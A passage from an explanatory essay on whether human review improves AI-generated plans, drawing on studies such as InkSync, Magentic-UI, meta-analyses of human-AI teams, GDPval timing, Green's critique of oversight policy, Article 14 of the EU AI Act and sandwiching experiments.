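2. Verify: the user can ask for search queries about the claim, each of which opens in an ordinary search engine.
3. Audit: once the text is finished, a separate view highlights everything that came from the model, so that the author or someone else can check each passage.

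To test these steps, the researchers had 35 professionals adapt e-mails from an imaginary travel agency for customers going to Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia. They secretly instructed GPT-4 to include subtle errors in about half of its suggestions. Participants kept 23.4 per cent of the wrong suggestions out of their e-mails without the warnings and searches, and 43.5 per cent with them. When somebody also audited the finished e-mail, the share of errors prevented or detected reached 73 per cent, which implies that auditors caught about half of the errors the writers had missed.

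Participants missed many errors even with help. They knew the system was unreliable, rating its accuracy 3.2 out of 5, yet they still accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions when they could start a search with one click. They started an average of only two checks per e-mail, although a check took 44 seconds on average. They had about five minutes for the whole task, so time pressure may partly explain this.

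The test differs from ordinary use in ways that could make the aids look better or worse. The planted errors were far more common than errors from a current model would be, and people probably grow less watchful when errors are rare. Laban and colleagues also list the session without aids first. If everyone did the sessions in that order, participants may have grown more suspicious by the second one, with or without the aids.

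InkSync's warning is also less useful for a plan that a model has written from scratch. Every line of a machine-written menu is new, so the warning would appear everywhere instead of drawing attention to a few additions, as it can in an e-mail that a person wrote. It can't reveal that a recipe leaves out a step, because it responds only to what the model adds.

An earlier experiment with 52 people's e-mails tested simpler help. One version of the editor underlined typing errors and informal phrases without being asked. E-mails edited with it averaged 7.0 such faults, compared with 12.9 after editing by hand and 12.8 with an ordinary chat window. Access to a capable model made almost no difference unless it marked particular words. Unlike a hidden allergen, though, these faults are obvious once someone marks them.

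### Planning and working with an agent

Other systems are designed to catch misunderstandings before an agent acts on them. The agent that Microsoft researchers describe in *Magentic-UI* first asks a question if the request is unclear. Users can edit its plan or take over its browser, as in the errands described earlier, but the agent doesn't carry out the plan until they accept it. It can also ask for help if it gets stuck.

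A separate safeguard covers actions that are hard to undo. The developers sorted actions into three classes. The agent may scroll a page freely, but it always needs permission to upload a file. For actions in between, such as clicking a button that might confirm a purchase, a language model determines whether the user must approve. Users therefore don't have to approve every click, which they would soon do out of habit.

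*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2024) describes a similar arrangement for scientific researchers. The plan sits inside the researcher's working document and shows the tasks, who does each one and how far the work has got. Either the researcher or the agent can carry out a given step. This suits people who know which steps they would rather not delegate. At home, a host might let the agent write the shopping list but read the labels himself.

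The most impressive figures for Magentic-UI come from tests with simulated users. The researchers gave the agent, running on GPT-4o, 162 questions that required searching the web, reading files or writing code. It answered 30.3 per cent correctly on its own, 42.6 per cent when a stronger model, o4-mini, played the user, and 51.9 per cent when GPT-4o played a user who had a human-written plan for solving each question. In that last test, the agent asked for help on only 10 per cent of the questions.

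The gain from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent is weak evidence of how much ordinary users would help. The written plans often contained the answer, and when the agent failed to produce an answer, as it did on 18 per cent of the questions, the simulated user gave one instead. Part of the gain may therefore come from the simulated user already knowing the solution. The researchers argue that real people could help even more because they can step in at any time. However, real people also get tired and overlook things.

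The twelve real people who tried the system on the pizza, tuna and aquarium errands gave it 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and three quarters agreed that it was easy to use. Most of their answers to the aquarium question were still wrong, which shows that people can find a system easy to use while it gives them wrong answers. Nobody did the errands without the shared plan, so the study can't show whether planning together prevented any errors.

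When an agent takes unusually long, users may have reason to check its answer more carefully. In a test on live websites, the agent's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its failed runs took 237 seconds, probably because it kept trying new approaches when something went wrong.

### Showing how the steps depend on each other

A numbered list can hide which steps need results from earlier ones. The diagrams that He and colleagues used in 2026 show this with arrows from each subtask to the ones that use its result. Each subtask has its own box, which lists the information it needs and the result it should produce. Users can run a single box and inspect its output before the next box uses it. In a recipe, an arrow might run from "make the stock" to "cook the rice in the stock", so a cook who deletes the first step can see what else she has to change.

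Such a display may point to the right places. When the researchers had three models each write 200 plans, the overall logic was usually sound, and most of the faults were in the links between steps, such as a later step using a different name for an earlier result. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and another 16 in an unusable format, while GPT-5-mini, a newer model, wrote five faulty plans. A reviewer of a newer model's plans would therefore have few errors to find, which makes automation bias more likely.

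But in the experiment with real people, both versions of the system showed the same kind of diagram and differed only in their editing tools, so it is unknown whether participants would have missed more errors with a plain list.

A simulated user had difficulty finding the exact place to repair a plan. GPT-5.4 played a user who commented on 51 faulty plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo. About 20 of the revised plans gave the right answer when it commented on the whole plan, but only one did when it had to select the faulty part and comment only on that. The natural faults were often spread across several steps, so correcting one step left the others wrong. A person might choose the faulty part better than the model, but would face the same difficulty if one error had affected several steps.

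### Checking a recipe or an itinerary at home

Nobody tested these aids on a recipe. InkSync's test on travel e-mails is the closest match to an itinerary, and its results support looking up particular claims outside the chat. At 44 seconds per claim, checking a dozen claims in a recipe would take about nine minutes, and checking 40 in a week's itinerary would take about half an hour. Few people will check everything, so it makes sense to start with errors that could hurt or strand someone, such as those about allergens in bottled sauces, the safe temperature for chicken, or the time of the last ferry.

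It also seems worthwhile to have the finished plan checked again, preferably by someone who didn't edit it. InkSync's auditors were given highlighted text and told to check every marked passage. At home, a partner could check the itinerary for one thing, such as whether each museum is open on the planned day. A partner who is asked only whether the trip looks all right is more likely to read quickly and miss errors.

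Omissions need a different approach because they leave the host nothing to look up. He could write down what the dinner requires before he reads the model's menu, including that no bottle, oil or garnish may contain fish. None of these studies tested such a list, but the idea follows from how anchoring works, since the list gives him something besides the menu itself to check the menu against.

If he then asks the model to replace the salad, he should check the new menu as carefully as the first, since the replacement may also contain fish sauce. Before making an edit of his own, he should be able to name the error he is fixing or the preference he is adding. He can do that if he replaces the tart because his oven is small, but not if he moves the chicken's start time because the timetable looks too tidy, a change that could leave the chicken undercooked when the guests sit down.

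## When is human review worth having, and what follows for oversight?

Reviewing a plan takes time and can make the plan worse, so it isn't always worth doing. Its value depends on how often the model is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer fixes, how many sound plans the reviewer damages, and how much harm each kind of error does. Single experiments rarely measure all of these. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give broader evidence on when people improve on a machine's work.

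### Combinations of people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most were a form of review.

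On average, the combinations did worse than whichever party had done better alone, with Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result was better than only about 41 per cent of the stronger party's results alone. The combinations beat people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but that figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs of publication bias in favour of such gains.

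The table gives *g* for the combination against each of the three baselines.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Against the better party | Against people alone | Against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Decisions | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |

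The last column is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to edit a plan, because it compares the combined result with the AI's own output. The gain is large for creating content, at 1.07. But only 34 of the 370 effect sizes (9 per cent) came from tasks in which people created something. The AI systems in those tasks also date from mid-2023 or earlier, and a person could add more to the prose of a 2021 model than to that of a 2026 one.

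Human-AI combinations had a gain of 0.19 over the better of humans or AI alone when creating content, but the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so there may have been no gain. The data do show that combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions. The press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), goes further and claims that for many creative tasks the combination was often better than the best of humans or AI alone.

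In one of the content experiments, Lai and colleagues studied post-editing by letting people edit an AI system's summaries of posts. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the AI's summaries scored 4.7 out of 7, the edited ones 5.5, and those people wrote alone 5.8. Reviewers ranked the three translations of the Vonnegut story in the same order.

The relative strength of people and the AI mattered more than any other factor the researchers examined. They illustrate this with an experiment that kept the design, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people scored 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Malone suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best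 together* that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Participants' expertise made no significant difference, and neither did explanations or a display of the AI's confidence. An expert doctor can still be less accurate than the AI at a particular diagnosis, and then the doctor's changes are likely to do harm on average. This may explain why expertise made no difference here, even though skill mattered in so many other experiments.

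The comparison with the better party is also somewhat harsh. The researchers identified that party from the results, so when the two were close, the one used as the baseline may have scored higher by chance. A family choosing between its own judgement and a chatbot's doesn't know in advance which is better.

### Better ideas, but more alike

The other meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), combined 28 studies of creative work with 8,214 participants, most of them using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or other generative models of that period. People who used a model were more creative than people who didn't (*g* = 0.27), and models alone were about as creative as people alone (*g* = −0.05).

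The confidence interval for the gain of 0.27 runs from 0.02 to 0.53, and it includes zero when certain studies are left out. The gain also varied widely by group and task. Lay people gained 0.65 from having a model, while the estimates for participants from universities and from business were close to zero. Ideas for products improved by 0.74, but creative writing improved by only 0.05.

These results agree with several experiments described earlier but don't independently confirm them, because the 28 studies include the poetry experiments by McGuire and colleagues and the advertising experiment by Chen and Chan.

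People's ideas became much more alike when a model helped them (*g* = −0.86). This estimate comes from only six observations in four studies, but it stayed clearly negative when the researchers removed any one of them. The loss of variety may depend on how people use the model, since answering GPT-4.1's questions did not make people's ideas for car features more alike.

Holzner and colleagues did not pool comparisons between edited output and the model's unaided output, so their figures can't be used to judge whether a human editor improves a draft. They mention work that found no significant gain from adding human input to model-generated content. They also measured creativity, which is weak evidence of whether a recipe works or an itinerary stays within budget.

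### The break-even rule

For plans that are either right or wrong, simple arithmetic shows when editing helps. Suppose a share *q* of a model's plans is flawed, and an editor has a repair rate of *r* and a spoil rate of *s*. Editing adds *qr* good plans and removes (1 − *q*)*s*, so

change in the share of good plans = *qr* − (1 − *q*)*s*

This is positive only if

*q* > *s*/(*r* + *s*)

An editor who is as likely to spoil a sound plan as to fix a flawed one helps only if more than half of the plans are flawed, but an editor who never spoils sound plans helps whenever there is anything to fix.

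In the everyday-task experiment by He and colleagues, people could edit the plans of a GPT-3.5 agent. When the agent carried out the plans without supervision, editing raised the success rate from 0 to 10 per cent on the currency task, whose plan was flawed, and lowered it from 95 to 75 per cent on the alarm task, whose plan was sound. Taking the gain of 0.10 as *r* and the loss of 0.20 as *s* gives a break-even point of 0.20/(0.10 + 0.20), or two thirds. Editing by users like these would therefore raise the agent's overall success rate only if more than two thirds of its plans were flawed.

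This illustration uses two selected tasks and does not estimate how ordinary users perform. The two figures are differences between groups of people, so nobody observed individual plans being repaired or spoiled. The currency and alarm tasks were the only two in which editing significantly changed the success rate. Success fell when users edited the other two flawed plans, and an editor who repairs nothing can't break even at any *q*. When users also supervised the execution, the same calculation gives 0.07/(0.13 + 0.07), or about a third.

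Half of the six plans in the experiment were flawed. This is below the rule's threshold of two thirds, so the rule predicts that editing would lower the average success rate by 5 percentage points. The rate fell by 7 points, from 54 to 47 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant. The match is also not independent evidence for the rule, because the rule's rates came from two of the same six tasks.

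One would expect a low repair rate and a high spoil rate from people who can't tell good plans from bad. He et al. asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Among those who could read the plans but not change them, about 13 per cent distrusted the flawed plans, and about the same share distrusted the sound ones, averaged across tasks and groups. The measure is imperfect because the agent often completed the credit card task despite the flaw in its plan.

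An expert could have a very different break-even point. For a hypothetical expert who repairs 60 per cent of flawed plans and damages 2 per cent of sound ones, it is 0.02/0.62, or about 3 per cent. The table shows how many good plans in every 100 each editor would add or remove.

| Flawed plans in 100 | Lay editor (*r* = 0.10, *s* = 0.20) | Hypothetical expert (*r* = 0.60, *s* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
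| 70 | +1 | +41 |
| 50 | −5 | +29 |
| 20 | −14 | +10 |
| 5 | −19 | +1 |
| 1 | −20 | −1 |

Whether human review is worth having depends largely on what counts as a flaw. An itinerary may fully satisfy the written request. But if the family also needs an early dinner every day and hasn't mentioned it, most of the model's itineraries will be flawed for that family, who can easily fix them. The same person's review can therefore be worth having when they supply preferences but not when they look for errors.

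### When one error is worse than another

The rule treats every flaw as equally bad. That is reasonable for alarms but not for a dinner where one mistake could put a guest in hospital and another would only make the potatoes bland. If repairing a flaw is worth *k* times as much as avoiding a spoiled plan, the condition becomes

*q* > *s*/(*kr* + *s*)

In the early 2023 test of ChatGPT, about 7 per cent of the diets for people with allergies contained the allergen. If a lay editor with the rates from the table reviewed 100 such diets, he would on average repair 0.7 dangerous ones and spoil 18.6 safe ones. Review is worthwhile only if keeping an allergen out of one diet matters more than spoiling about 27 safe ones, as it surely does for a guest with a severe allergy.

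However, this assumes that spoiling a plan only makes it less pleasant. The host in the opening example added barbecue sauce, which may contain fish. If more than about one in 27 of the spoiling edits introduced an allergen, the editor would put more allergens into the meals than he took out, and no value of *k* could justify the review. He would do better to check the labels, remove anything unsafe and leave the rest of the menu as it is, because he would then be unlikely to add a hazard, even if he missed one.

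Vaccaro and colleagues caution that most of the experiments they pooled measured only overall accuracy. They argue that when rare errors have extremely serious consequences, including people may be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, provided it reduces the number of those errors. They suggest evaluating systems by how often each kind of error occurs and how serious its consequences are, which few experimenters had done.

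### The cost of checking

Even a review that improves the result may take longer than it is worth. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) worked out how much time review takes for professional tasks in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and slide decks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and others in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

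The researchers imagined an expert who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if the result isn't good enough. With *M* for the model's time, *R* for the review, *H* for the time she would need alone and *w* for the model's win rate (how often graders prefer its work to the expert's), the expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

On average, experts took 404 minutes to do a task themselves (*H*) and 109 minutes to review the model's output (*R*). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 per cent, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This saves the expert about 44 minutes per task.

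The model saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 28 per cent here. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time approaches (*M* + *R*)/*w*, and the break-even point is the same. In the table, a figure above 1 means the expert finishes faster than she would alone.

| Model | Win rate | Speed with one attempt | Speed with unlimited attempts |
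|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

If we ignored the review, GPT-5 would look 90 times as fast as the expert, and GPT-4o would look 327 times as fast. But an expert who checked GPT-4o's work and redid the failures would finish later than if she had never used it.

Win rates are much higher now. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 83.0 for GPT-5.4, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include ties, whereas the formula counts only wins, so they aren't directly comparable with the table, though a tied output is presumably good enough to use. Putting 84.9 per cent into the formula and leaving the times unchanged gives about 175 minutes, or 2.3 times the expert's speed. Review would take more than 60 per cent of that remaining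 time, so an expert in a hurry would have a strong reason to skip it.

The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises whether the result is good enough, but two expert graders agreed on a comparison only 71 per cent of the time. It also assumes that she discards a failed attempt, when she might be able to fix it in half an hour. And it leaves out the harm from severe mistakes. Graders who re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost to the human expert rated about 3 per cent of those losses as catastrophic, for instance because the work gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. That is at most about two in every 100 tasks, but a single one could do more damage than all the time saved is worth.

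Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models detailed instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to about two fifths of their length. People seldom write a full brief at home, so the models' win rates may be lower there. People may also spend less time reviewing at home, which lowers the break-even point. If a family needs two hours to plan a weekend away and 20 minutes to check a model's plan, the model saves time if the family would accept more than one plan in six.

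### Repairing or rebuilding a business plan

*Human, AI, or both?* (Khajehpour and Pina, 2026), a classroom study, measured both time and quality for three versions of the same work. Eleven groups of management students in Berlin assessed two countries as markets for a company planning to expand abroad. Each group first made a set of slides without AI, using official economic data. It then gave the same instructions to ChatGPT, using GPT-5 with Deep Research in January 2026. Finally, part of the group corrected ChatGPT's slides.

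Making the slides with ChatGPT took about 40 per cent less working time than making them by hand. Correcting the ChatGPT slides used up the time saved, so the two methods took the same time on average. Four of the ten groups with complete records spent longer on the corrected version than on the one they had made by hand.

The average grades were 81 for the students' own slides, 85 for ChatGPT's and 84 for the corrected ones. Individual groups' grades showed large changes in both directions that aren't visible in these averages. The table lists the groups from the largest gain to the largest loss.

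| Group | ChatGPT alone | Corrected by students | Change | Students alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 90 | +40 | 90 |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | +20 | 70 |
| 9 | 80 | 90 | +10 | 70 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 7 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| 6 | 90 | 80 | −10 | 80 |
| 11 | 100 | 90 | −10 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | −20 | 80 |
| 8 | 80 | 60 | −20 | 70 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | −20 | 80 |

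Students' corrections raised the grade in three groups, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in three. The paper's text describes only one of the five losses. Both of ChatGPT's worst sets of slides improved, but three of its five perfect ones got worse. If a grade of 90 or more counts as good, students repaired two of the four flawed sets and spoiled three of the seven good ones. At those rates, correction increases the number of good sets only if more than 46 per cent are flawed to begin with. Only 36 per cent of ChatGPT's were, so correcting them left one fewer good set.

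In groups 2, 3, 5, 6 and 10, the corrected slides got the same grade as the students' own slides, whether ChatGPT had done better or worse. This may be because the students replaced ChatGPT's charts with ones they had already made. Such changes can go wrong. For example, group 7 had plotted exchange rates as yearly percentage changes when the task called for levels, and then marked ChatGPT's correct chart as an error because it looked different from the group's.

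With 11 groups and grades in steps of ten, these patterns could easily be due to chance. A perfect grade can only go down, nothing indicates that the grading was blind, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. But it is the closest to a full three-way comparison on a practical document, even though it involves students rather than experts or ordinary users.

Khajehpour and Pina recommend keeping the AI's output if the data and calculations are right, editing it if the structure is sound and the defects are minor, and starting again if basic errors undermine the whole. The advice is sensible, but their grades don't support starting again. The two sets of AI slides that scored 50 took an hour of working time each to correct, and then matched the students' own, which had taken three and four hours. However, the students already had the right data by then, which an editor normally wouldn't.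 The advice also requires an editor to judge how bad the errors are, and Group 7 misjudged this for a chart it had just made.

### As models improve

Better models lower *q*, and this alone can make a useful reviewer harmful. The hypothetical expert in the earlier table adds ten good plans in every 100 when a fifth of the model's plans are flawed. When only one in 100 is flawed, the same expert, working just as carefully, leaves one fewer good plan in every 100 than the model produced. The change would be hard to notice, because everyone involved would remember how many errors the expert used to catch.

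The repair and spoil rates are likely to change as models improve, though. The remaining errors are probably harder to find, which should lower the repair rate, but the spoil rate may fall too. Nobody has followed the same reviewers through several generations of a model to see which effect is larger.

Knowing when review has stopped helping requires measuring all three quantities. Counting only the errors that reviewers catch leaves out the sound plans they damage. A company could take a random sample of plans, keep a copy of each from before the review, and have other experts grade both versions without knowing which is which.

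Human review may be more useful for some parts of a plan than for others. A family could reasonably leave the order of the flights alone and spend its time checking whether the plan meets the family's unstated needs, which were GPT-5.6's weak point in *TREK*.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued that laws often require human review without evidence that it works. He examined 41 policies on how public bodies may use algorithms, for example to judge the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

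Green found that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, because they tend to defer to a faulty algorithm or override it in the wrong cases. Requiring human review can therefore make matters worse, since it reassures the public about a system that may not deserve their trust. It also lets the agency and the software's supplier blame the official who approved the decision.

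Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its reviewers can do the job. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the system. In terms of the break-even rule, the agency would have to measure the repair and spoil rates before claiming that review is a safeguard.

His evidence comes mainly from official decisions about other people. Someone who reviews her own holiday plan has more reason to pay attention and has information the software lacks. But the problem of misplaced reassurance also applies to household tools. When the makers of a meal-planning app tell users to check every recipe for allergens, they shift responsibility to people who may not know that Caesar dressing contains fish.

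### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a rule of the kind that Green criticised, but a more detailed one. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people responsible for it must be able to:

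- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

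These duties do not apply yet. They were to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

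Article 14 doesn't cover an ordinary recipe chatbot or holiday planner, because neither is a high-risk system. It normally wouldn't cover a tool that helps a teacher draft lessons either, but it would cover one that marks pupils' exams.

Article 14 partly addresses Green's critique by naming automation bias and placing the duty on the system's maker as well as the person using it. But it requires that people be able to override an output, not that their overrides improve the results, so a system could meet every requirement even if its reviewers made more decisions worse than better. Being aware of automation bias may not help much. The professionals who tested InkSync rated its accuracy as low and still accepted most of its wrong suggestions.

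### Other reasons for review

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes other than raising average quality, such as obtaining consent. When an agent shows a traveller an itinerary before paying for it, her approval makes the trip her own choice, even if she changes nothing. Approving or refusing the plan is also less risky than rewriting it, because she can't introduce a new error. But her approval means little if she can't tell what she is agreeing to, for example because the summary omits the hotel's cancellation terms.

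Another purpose of review is accountability. If a diet plan harms a patient, the patient needs to know who is responsible, and a dietitian who signed the plan can explain the decision and answer for it in a way that software can't. Green's objection is strongest here, because a dietitian who has two minutes to approve each plan takes the blame for errors she had no real chance of finding. It would be fairer to hold the clinic accountable for giving her enough time and a nutrient database.

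Defenders of human review also point to rare, severe errors. Such errors can justify a review that lowers average quality, but only if reviewers catch them. Designers can test whether they do by planting a few such errors and counting how many the reviewers notice, as InkSync's designers did with travel e-mails. If the reviewers miss nearly all of them, an automatic check, such as a program that compares every ingredient with a list of allergens, would be a better safeguard.

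### Sandwiching

At home, there is usually no expert available to check a plan. AI safety researchers study a similar problem, because they expect models to do work that no human expert can judge. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this problem in advance, now known as sandwiching. The researcher picks a task at which the model is more capable than lay people but less capable than experts. Lay people then try to get expert-quality results from the model without help from experts. At the end, experts judge how close they came.

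The test is useful because the experts are absent during the task. This puts the lay people in the position everyone would be in with a model better than any human, but the researchers can still find out who was right.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions from specialist subjects and questions about passages too long to read in the time allowed. They could discuss each question with an often-wrong chat assistant built on a 2022 language model. People with the assistant did substantially better than either people or the model alone, but not as well as experts.

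This result is better than the average for decisions in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where combinations of humans and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. One possible reason is that participants could question the assistant and look for contradictions in its answers, while people in many of the older experiments saw only a prediction, sometimes with an explanation. But Bowman and colleagues presented the experiment as a proof of concept, and choosing among a few given answers is easier than finding a fault in a plan that seems complete.

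Sandwiching would suit household plans well, since lay users, models and experts are all available and hiring experts to judge the plans is fairly cheap. Hosts could use a chatbot to check 50 menus for a guest with a fish allergy and change whatever they thought unsafe. A dietitian who had taken no part would then grade the original and edited menus. Half of the original menus should be safe, so that the test also measures how often hosts, encouraged by the chatbot, add fish to a dinner that had none.
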